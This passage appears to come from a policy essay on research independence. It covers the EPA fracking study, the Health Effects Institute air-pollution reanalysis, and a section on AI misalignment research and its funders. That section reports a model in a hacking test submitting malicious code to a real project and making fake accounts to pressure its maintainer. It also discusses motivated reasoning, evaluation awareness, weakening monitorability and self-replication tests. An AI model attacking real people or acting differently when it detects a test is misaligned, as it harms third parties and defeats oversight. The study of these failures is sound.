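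A 30-member panel of the EPA's Science Advisory Board, a body of outside experts, reviewed the draft. In August 2016 the board said the agency had not supported the sentence with numbers. "Widespread" describes how common something is, so the EPA needed to know how many wells had caused contamination and how many had not. The board also asked why the prospective studies were missing. Damascus Citizens for Sustainability's *Potential Impacts of Fracking on Drinking Water Resources (EPA Study)*, a page by a group campaigning on the issue, emphasises the board's warning that local damage could be severe. The board wanted the report to cover three places where residents had blamed fracturing for bad water: Dimock in Pennsylvania, Pavillion in Wyoming and Parker County in Texas.

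Four board members disagreed, calling the sentence "clear, unambiguous, concise" and seeing no need to change it, according to the National Law Review. Resources' *Is the Science Advisory Board's Critique of EPA's Fracking Report Justified* argued that the board could have been more charitable. The majority had the stronger case because so few of the available records included measurements from before drilling. Still, the dissenters had a reasonable point, since contamination on a national scale would probably have left some trace in those records.

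The EPA's final report, *Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas* (December 2016), dropped the sentence and concluded that fracturing can affect drinking water under some circumstances. Thomas Burke, the agency's science adviser, said the sentence "could not be quantitatively supported", according to E&E News' *EPA study cites problems, drops 'widespread, systemic' phrase*. Industry groups condemned the change. Over eighteen months, the EPA had given each side a conclusion to quote and a reason to suspect political interference.

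The study did not decide policy either. A 2005 law had exempted most fracturing from the main federal rules on injecting fluids underground, so no finding would have obliged the EPA to regulate it. New York State announced a ban in December 2014 without waiting for the draft. Researchers were still looking for better evidence in 2025, when the Health Effects Institute in Boston published a study of south-western Pennsylvania. It found small increases in barium and strontium in some groundwater, linked to leaks or spills.

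### How the Health Effects Institute works

The EPA and carmakers set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in 1980 to study how vehicle pollution affects health. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered dismissed. HEI has typically received half its money from the EPA and half from the vehicle industry, so neither could easily accuse the other of buying the results.

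An independent board governs HEI, which consults its sponsors on a five-year research plan. A research committee invites proposals and selects studies, subject to the board's approval. A separate review committee examines each finished study and publishes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses alongside the report. According to the federal award record on HigherGov, every study that HEI funds under its current EPA grant must lead to a published report. A sponsor therefore cannot prevent the publication of a result it dislikes.

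### Why two studies of air pollution needed a second look

HEI's best-known project concerned the fine particles that the acid rain program had treated mainly as a cause of haze. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 it reported that death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. A study using American Cancer Society data followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities from 1982 to 1989 and found a 17 per cent difference.

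In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these studies to set its first limits on fine particles. Critics suspected that the researchers had not fully accounted for smoking or lack of exercise, or had measured pollution over too few years. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists demanded the original data. Harvard had promised to keep participants' medical information confidential, so it could not publish all the data. But people who had to pay for cleaner air could fairly object to relying on data that nobody outside the research teams could check.

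In April 1997 Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organise an independent reanalysis, and the American Cancer Society later asked it to include the second study. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the overseers and analysts were chosen. HEI's board appointed nine experts to oversee the work. It excluded anyone who had worked on either study, but did not automatically reject people who had expressed opinions on the new limits. Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis. The overseers considered whether applicants had done research to support one side's position, had close ties to the original scientists or had helped to write the EPA's scientific review. They chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

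Everyone involved signed a data agreement in March 1998. Harvard and the Cancer Society kept ownership of their records but gave Krewski's team complete access. The team had to work in a secure computing facility, protect participants' identities, and return or destroy its copies at the end. HEI's reviewers could see the new data under similar confidentiality terms. The original scientists answered questions and could publish comments on the results, but they took no part in the reanalysis.

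HEI also let critics influence the questions. It held a workshop for 75 people, including the original scientists and critics of their work. An advisory board from industry, government, universities and other organisations commented on the plan, and HEI presented it for public comment in April 1998. These consultations settled in advance many points that the bisphenol A scientists later left open.

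### What the reanalysis found and who accepted it

Auditors first compared a sample of the data with the original records. They found some errors, including 14 deaths missing from the Six Cities analysis, but none made a material difference. Krewski's team then repeated the calculations with the original methods. For the first study, it found a 28 per cent difference in death rates, compared with 26 per cent originally. For the second, it found 18 per cent, compared with 17.

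Krewski's team then put the results to a harder test by analysing the data with different methods. They added factors such as exercise, income, climate and the number of hospital beds, and most made little difference. But neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and death rates, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated cities would. When the team allowed for this, the association between fine particles and death rates became weaker but did not disappear. Including sulphur dioxide, which comes from many of the same chimneys, weakened it further. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. HEI's reviewers agreed, and added that no single study of this kind could prove cause and effect.

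The reanalysis therefore confirmed the original results but gave critics some new arguments. It mainly made it hard to claim that the scientists had invented or miscalculated their findings. A federal appeals court upheld the limits on fine particles in 2002. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Groundbreaking air pollution study marks 30 years* says that many later studies supported the Six Cities findings and that governments adopted stricter limits.

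Some politicians never accepted the arrangement for the data. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes how they kept attacking the work as "secret science". Krewski's team had already checked the records, so the dispute was mostly about whether the government should use research that the public cannot inspect. Someone could sincerely believe it should not, but applying that principle strictly would exclude most long-term medical studies of identifiable people.

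In January 2026 the EPA decided to stop calculating the monetary value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits, according to *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026). Health benefits made up nearly all of the estimated benefit of the acid rain law. The EPA can leave such benefits out of its calculations without showing that the studies behind them were wrong, and making research independent cannot prevent that.

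### Half the money, or less

HEI's balance between government and industry money has also weakened. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives these figures for its financial years, which end in June:

| Source of money | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
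| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |

The EPA still supplied more than half of HEI's total income in 2025, but much of this was for research on energy, including oil and gas production. Outside the energy contracts, the EPA's share of the combined government and industry money fell from 45 to 30 per cent. HEI also spent $2.5 million more than it received that year.

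In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI a new $15 million grant that runs until August 2030. That averages $3 million a year, so if industry contributions stay the same, the EPA's share will recover only to about 36 per cent. The board and committees still separate carmakers from the research, so the unequal funding does not show that carmakers influence the results. But equal funding was the feature that outsiders could most easily understand, and HEI cannot maintain it if one sponsor cuts its contribution.

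### Did independence bring acceptance?

The table below shows who held each power in the main programs. "Open" means no company or agency could stop other researchers from studying the subject. The last column is a judgement about whether the main opposing parties accepted the findings, not whether they agreed on a policy.

| Research | Paid | Appointed | Set the question | Controlled access | Decided on publication | Accepted? |
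|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, 1923–24 | GM, then Ethyl | Bureau of Mines | GM and Bureau | Manufacturers | Bureau, with Ethyl's approval | No |
| Lead, 1925–26 | Government | Surgeon General | Public conference | Cooperating employers | Government | Mostly, at the time |
| Reactor cooling | AEC | AEC | AEC | AEC and manufacturers | AEC | No |
| Recombinant DNA | NIH | NIH | NIH | Open | Scientists | Mostly |
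| Ozone and CFCs | Mainly governments | Agencies | Agencies | Open | Scientists and agencies | Yes |
| Acid rain | Government | Agencies | Congress and agencies | Open | Agencies | Partly |
| Climate | Government | Agencies | Congress and agencies | Open | Agencies | Partly |
| Power lines | Government and utilities | NIEHS and energy department | Congress and agencies | Mostly open | NIEHS | Mostly |
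| Phones, US | Government | National Toxicology Program | FDA and the program | Open | The program | No |
| Phones, Britain | Government and companies | Independent committee | Independent committee | Mostly open | Scientists and committee | Mostly |
| Bisphenol A | Government | FDA and NIEHS | Agencies and scientists | FDA laboratory | Agencies and scientists | No |
| GM crops, Britain | Government | Government | Government and advisers | Seed companies and farmers | Scientists | Except on maize |
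| GM crops, Switzerland | Government | National science funder | Government and funder | Mostly open | Scientists and funder | Partly |
| Fracturing | Government | EPA | Congress and EPA | Drilling companies | EPA | No |
| Fine particles | Government and industry | HEI | HEI, after consultation | Harvard and Cancer Society, by contract | HEI | Mostly |

Opponents rejected the findings of the American phone study, the bisphenol A program and the fracturing study, even though the government paid for all three. Industry money did not prevent acceptance of other research. Companies helped pay for the British phone research and for HEI, and utilities provided matching funds for the power-line program.

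Recombinant DNA is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that the powers must be separated. The NIH held most of them, much as the AEC did with reactors, yet most people eventually accepted its conclusions. It probably helped that the NIH revised its rules openly and that many other laboratories could examine the same bacteria. Having scientists from wildlife groups on the steering committee may have similarly helped the British crop trials.

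Control over access and publication harmed the research programs more than funding alone did. Ethyl's right to approve the Bureau of Mines' papers gave critics a good reason to distrust them, whatever the experiments found. Without the drilling companies' cooperation, the EPA could not collect the measurements that would have tested its most disputed claim. HEI did better because the owners of the data, the people checking it and the organisation publishing the results agreed on terms before anyone knew what the findings would be.

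The cases are too few and too different to show how much each arrangement contributed, because acceptance also depended on what people stood to lose. People can also accept inadequate research. The 1925 committee was publicly funded and included respected professors, and its doctors did not know which men had been exposed. Most health officials accepted its report, and Americans burned leaded petrol for another seventy years.

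## What is disputed about AI misalignment, and which parts could research settle?

People arguing about AI misalignment conflate four questions that need different evidence: how often present models act against instructions, what in their training causes it, whether tests predict behaviour in ordinary use, and whether findings about present models will hold for much more capable ones. Schmidt Sciences, an American funder, invites proposals on all four in its 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, and also asks for a better definition of misalignment and a way to measure it.

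| Question | Evidence that would bear on it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| How often do present models act against instructions? | Counts from many varied tests and from records of real use | Rates vary greatly with the task, and rare failures need huge samples |
| What in training causes it? | Training runs that differ in only one respect | Developers control the training |
| Do tests predict behaviour in use? | Predictions based on tests, checked against records of the same model in use | Models may recognise the tests |
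| Do findings carry over to much more capable systems? | Predictions about each new model, made before its release | The systems do not exist yet |

### How often do models break the rules?

Current AI models do sometimes act against instructions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability (*Updates on AISI's work*).

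In a more serious case the same month, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, an exercise in which it had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with internet access and with some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that this caused no real-world harm.

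Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a model works from a written summary of its progress. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Another program simulated the internet's responses, so nothing left the laboratory. With all 16 statements included, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 31 per cent.

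The researchers also stopped the replays and asked the model about the attack. Once they had added about four statements, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they had said this. But the finding partly depended on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models gave answers that clearly conflicted with their actions.

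The group then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times each, to see whether the incident was a fluke. The table shows the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
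| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The two zeros are less reassuring than they look. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure would put the rate below 1 per cent if the runs were independent, but Opus 5.5 did each exercise three times. If repeats of one exercise tend to end the same way, the sample is effectively closer to 100 and the bound closer to 3 per cent. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. The 8 per cent for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because most of its runs ended early after reaching the limit on how much text the model could handle.

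Other ways of counting give far lower rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which a model might have reached the internet. The company found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to somebody else's system, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth that the search had missed, widened the search to 481 million records of many kinds, and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but most of those records gave the model no opportunity to attack anybody. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for a different kind of misbehaviour, sabotage of AI safety research, and confirmed no case of it.

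These results do not conflict, because they concern different questions. Researchers can settle how often a given model breaks a given rule in one kind of task, but they cannot give a government a single figure for how misaligned AI is, just as they could not give it one for how dangerous chemicals are.

### What in training causes it?

In the incident and in many replays, Mythos 5 wrongly stated that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for this conclusion. For example, in 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as if it proved that no human was involved, though many human programmers keep such files. All of the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models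 did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. They say their evidence is indirect because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. A developer could train two copies of a model the same way, except that one copy gets no reward for completing a task by a forbidden route, and then put both through the replays. If only the other copy kept attacking, the evidence for the explanation would be much stronger. Anthropic could run this comparison on its own models, but AISI would need the company's help. The result might also depend on the developer's methods, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison at other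 developers.

### Are researchers repeating the mistakes of ape-language studies?

Some scientists think misalignment researchers read too much into what models do. In the 1970s several psychologists taught sign language to apes and reported that the animals could make sentences. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of these projects with a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied the videotapes and concluded that Nim had mostly been copying signs its teachers had just made.

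Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned aims, has weaknesses similar to those of research on apes. They say the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They urge scheming researchers to avoid these mistakes. They work at AISI, so they do not dismiss the whole subject.

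One reply is that a single example can be good evidence. It proves that something can happen, even if it shows little about how often, and an engineer would not ignore a single bridge collapse. Another is that the maintainer was in the same danger whether Mythos 5 was scheming, confused or imitating something in its training data, so a regulator who wants to prevent the attack does not need to know which it was.

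The incident study also partly answers the complaint about method, because the researchers varied what the model had been told, ran 225 replays for each model and counted the results. But "motivated reasoning" is a human trait, and Järviniemi and colleagues admit that the model's motives are hard to analyse, so the criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* still has force on this point. Knowing the motives would matter for policy. Developers may be able to correct a model that argues itself into finishing a task whatever the consequences, but one that hides its aims would be much harder to correct because it might behave well in every test. Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer but wrote out its plans in reasoning that researchers could read, which fits the first description better.

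### When a model recognises the test

An AI model can pick up cues from its testers, as the chimpanzee Nim did from its teachers. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change how it behaves. Researchers usually measure it by reading the reasoning a model writes while it works and counting how often that reasoning mentions the possibility of a test.

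Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of the simulated hacking exercises, though it identified the purpose 45 per cent of the time when researchers asked afterwards. Later Anthropic models raised that possibility much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the later models attacked less because they are better behaved or because they are better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason.

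The problem has since become worse. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model could have considered this without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more direct measure of whether models act on it, in which Anthropic looks inside the model for signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice. The company found such signs in 43 per cent of its test records for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5.

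The same post criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, and research could help address it. Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, includes experiments that inhibit the internal signals of evaluation awareness. If a model behaves much worse without those signals, its good results in ordinary tests are weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The method is imperfect, because inhibiting one signal may disturb others.

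Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89 per cent of the exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may have carried out some of its attacks only because it treated the victims as imaginary. But a model can also judge real people to be imaginary, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that, in 0.76 per cent of the company's real internal use, a model's reasoning showed that it thought it was in a simulation. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model suspects a simulation.

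Tests can also fail to predict behaviour for more ordinary reasons. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it judged the model to be roughly as aligned as Opus 4.8. In AISI's later exercises, one of the two models attacked in 60 per cent of runs and the other in 8 per cent. Both assessments could be right, since Anthropic's covered many kinds of behaviour and AISI's only one, but a good average had hidden a serious weakness. Researchers could measure how often this happens if developers published predicted rates for specific kinds of misbehaviour before each release and let outsiders compare those predictions with records of use.

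The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that governments should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release and live monitoring. Monitoring real use avoids much of the problem of artificial tests, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

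### What would 3,000 clean runs show?

Suppose researchers run a model through 3,000 realistic tasks and it never breaks a rule. By the rule of three, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If people use the model ten million times a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures a day. Most might be trivial, but the test could not rule out serious ones.

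To lower the limit to one failure a day, the researchers would need 30 million runs without a failure. That is far fewer than Weinberg's eight billion mice, and computers can do many runs at once. If each run cost a dollar, the total would be $30 million, about as much as the American study of phones and rats, though long tasks can cost much more. So for a single well-defined failure, sample size alone need not stop researchers from answering the question.

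Evaluation awareness is harder to overcome, because the rule of three applies only if future uses resemble the tests. If the model recognises 96 per cent of the 3,000 tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 120 runs provide evidence about its behaviour at other times. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises to 3/120, or 2.5 per cent, which would allow 250,000 failures a day. If the model recognises every test, the 3,000 clean runs set no limit on how often it fails elsewhere.

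This is the worst case, since many models that detect signs of a test may behave no differently. But the estimate could also be too favourable to the models, because the 120 unrecognised tests might have been unusually simple and given little incentive to break a rule. More runs of the same kind would not solve either problem. Researchers would need tests that models can't distinguish from real work, or a reliable estimate of how much recognition changes behaviour.

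### How does this differ from the earlier cases?

AI differs from the earlier hazards in two ways that matter for a research program. Developers replace the models being studied within months, and a model may detect that it is being tested.

A study of Mythos 5 may not describe the model people are using when the study comes out. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and the incident happened in July. By the time AISI published its investigation in late October, it had already tested several newer Anthropic models, and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Phone signals and maize varieties also went out of date during earlier research programs, but the problem was milder because a rat study from ten years ago still describes rats.

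Unlike rats, maize and magnetic fields, people behave differently when they're in an experiment, so the British phone researchers hid from their volunteers whether the signal was on. AI models may also behave differently when they're being tested. AI researchers therefore need a similar precaution, but they can't easily check whether it has worked.

One advantage of replacing models rapidly is that each new model lets researchers test whether conclusions about the last one still hold. If they wrote down their predictions before every release, they would soon have a record of how reliable such predictions are.

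### Will the findings hold for much more capable systems?

That record would help with the next model, but less with systems far beyond it. A model may behave well because it can't defeat its monitors, and that reason may disappear once a model can. Nobody can safely test this by giving a very capable system a real chance to escape human control.

This makes the question about much more capable systems the closest of the four to trans-science. Science can't answer part of it yet but might later, because a better theory of how training shapes a model's aims could justify predictions well beyond the models already tested. Without such a theory, people have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously.

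The Forecasting Research Institute measured disagreement about AI risk in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), an adversarial collaboration held in the spring of 2023. The participants were 11 people concerned about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and in video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

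The median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent at the start and 20 per cent at the end. The median sceptic moved from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they moved so little. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the history of more intelligent species driving out less intelligent ones.

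The participants also looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an independent AI testing organisation, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them, while the concerned group said that years of progress without such demonstrations would reassure them. But the participants' answers implied that resolving this crux would close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty.

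The expected effect is small partly because the same news can move both sides in the same direction. In an invented example, a concerned expert puts the risk at 20 per cent and thinks the dangerous ability has a 60 per cent chance of appearing. The expert would move to 24 per cent if it appears and 14 if it doesn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12 per cent, gives the ability a 20 per cent chance, and would move to 0.5 or 0.025. The gap between them, now about 20 points, would widen to 23.5 if the ability appears and narrow to 14 if it doesn't. Averaging their predictions gives the ability a 40 per cent chance of appearing and an expected gap of about 18 points. If they had agreed on how likely the ability was, the expected gap would not have changed.

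The disagreement was much smaller over a longer period. The median sceptic put the chance of a wider range of very bad outcomes in the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) lists this result among the most thought-provoking. The result suggests that part of the dispute is about timing, which evidence on the speed of AI progress could help to settle. But the study was small, and the institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the figures don't represent experts or forecasters in general.

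According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to an earlier tournament run by the same institute found that both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to AI benchmark results that later occurred. That is a reason to trust their short-term AI forecasts less, but it doesn't show that the concerned group is right about catastrophe.

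The crux about self-copying systems remains open, but the evidence has moved towards yes. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that two leading models passed more than 60 per cent of tests of the skills needed for self-replication, compared with about 5 per cent for models in 2023. The institute still thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed. The incidents of 2026 involved fake accounts and unauthorised access on the real internet, which are only part of the ability in question. Even if evaluators find the whole ability before 2030, the participants' estimates imply that most of their disagreement about catastrophe will remain.

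## What public research on misalignment exists, and how independent is it?

By the end of 2026, governments, charities and AI companies were all funding research on misalignment. Public bodies and charities often hold three of the five powers over research: paying for it, appointing the researchers and setting the question. The companies control access to their own models, and some also have a say over publication.

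### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British institute that tested Mythos 5, is probably the best-funded public body in the field. It describes itself as a research organisation within the government's science department, with over 100 technical staff. Unlike the Health Effects Institute, it has no independent board to protect it from its sponsors. Ministers can change its direction, as they did in February 2025, when they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and told it to concentrate on threats such as cyber-attacks and weapons.

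The department also promotes the AI industry, so its duties may conflict as the Atomic Energy Commission's did. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calls trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and says that alignment research "tackles this head-on". A minister who hopes research will increase trust in AI may not welcome evidence that people shouldn't trust it. The institute has so far published such evidence anyway, including an account of the incident that its own test caused. It also issues no licences, so unlike the commission, it has no past approvals to defend.

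The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that AISI's American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists £120 million for AISI in a government plan of 24 October, enough for about two years at that rate. The American acid rain program spent about $86 million in 1987, worth well over $200 million today, to study a single hazard. AISI has to cover misalignment and other subjects, such as hacking and the power of chatbots to persuade people.

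The institute has what it calls "priority access to top models" and a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Companies give this access voluntarily. They have good reasons to continue, since they get expert testing and a refusal would look bad, but they decide how much to show. Järviniemi and colleagues could replay the Mythos 5 incident hundreds of times, yet they lacked the details of Anthropic's training that might have explained it. The EPA had even less access when it studied fracturing, because it never got the wells it needed, but in both cases the missing evidence concerned the most disputed point.

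The British government also relies on AI companies for resources. Under the October plan, OpenAI and Anthropic will supply a new biosecurity laboratory with computing, model credits and other support worth up to £200 million, twice the public funding for the laboratory itself. The laboratory will not study misalignment, but a misalignment program that needed a lot of computing might have to consider a similar deal.

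### Grants from the Alignment Project

In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers working to make AI systems behave as people intend. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put the initial sum at £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. It offers up to £1 million per project, and sometimes more. At the launch, the UK government also promised up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services, as well as private investment for commercial ideas.

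OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the UK Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several charities, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports OpenAI's assurance that its money will not influence the choice of projects, which AISI oversees. Britain's mobile phone program took industry money on similar terms, and most people accepted its findings.

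The Alignment Project is less clearly separate from industry than the phone program was. The seven advisers who guide its research include Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine, a scientist at Google DeepMind. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, lists LawZero among the winners from more than 800 applications. LawZero is a non-profit founded by another adviser, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In a field this small, excluding everyone with an interest would exclude much of the expertise, so a more realistic safeguard is to keep advisers out of decisions about their own organisations.

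The project's purpose limits its usefulness to a government more than its funding does. It pays people in fields from mathematics to cognitive science to solve alignment, but does not ask them to work together to measure how common or dangerous misalignment is. One adviser, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI systems, hopes that technical research will clarify how severe the risks are. Some of it may, but sixty teams working on different questions are unlikely to produce an answer that a minister could act on.

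### Proofs instead of tests

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious long-term science, has put £59 million into a program called Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the program aims to use many AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the physical equipment they control.

Researchers first need a mathematical language for describing how such a system behaves and what it must never do. An AI could then design a controller for the system and supply a "proof certificate", a proof that the controller meets the requirements in the researchers' model of the system, which a computer can check efficiently. People would not have to know the AI's aims, because a harmful design should fail the check. But if the model leaves out a way for the real equipment to fail, a dangerous design could still pass.

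Teams at universities including Oxford, York and Edinburgh have worked on the theory. Much of it is mathematics that they can do without any company's permission, which gives them a kind of independence that model testers lack. The program could make the disputed risk matter less in the systems it covers, as cleaner reactors did in Weinberg's example, but a government can't use it to learn how often the AI models already in use break the rules.

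### The American centre stops publishing

The American government's testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. Chris Fall took over but resigned in July, after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of CAISSI's parent institute has also been CAISSI's acting director.

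In August members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the government had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money, which OpenAI had also urged policymakers to provide. Both predictions could come true, but a larger budget would do little for public confidence if the centre still published nothing.

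ABC News compares this arrangement with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards. Under President Biden, AI companies agreed to share details with the centre, but only voluntarily. In September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact, without explaining how the government would check that they complied.

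### The President's science advisers

Trump also created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first official meeting on 15 October. The officials adopted a charter that gives them 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. They also decided to ask the President's science advisers to report on the dangers of AI in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", the area closest to misalignment.

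This study will at least go directly to people who are about to make decisions. But a few months is long enough to review existing research and too short to do much new research. The officials discussed no new laws or rules at their meeting, so it isn't clear what decision the findings could change. In early November the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had commissioned the report, but gave no findings.

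One of the task force's vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. If the government shared those records, researchers could compare failures in real use with test results.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with staff-like access inside an AI company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit a team of them, citing as a precedent the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to people from METR, a non-profit testing organisation. Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access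 to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto their publications, the latter a point emphasised in Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. METR has no obvious financial reason to please Anthropic. It is a charity that lives on donations, although AI companies let it use their models for free. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, according to its *Updates*. That is seven times the yearly budget of CAISI, the American government's own testing centre.

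OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

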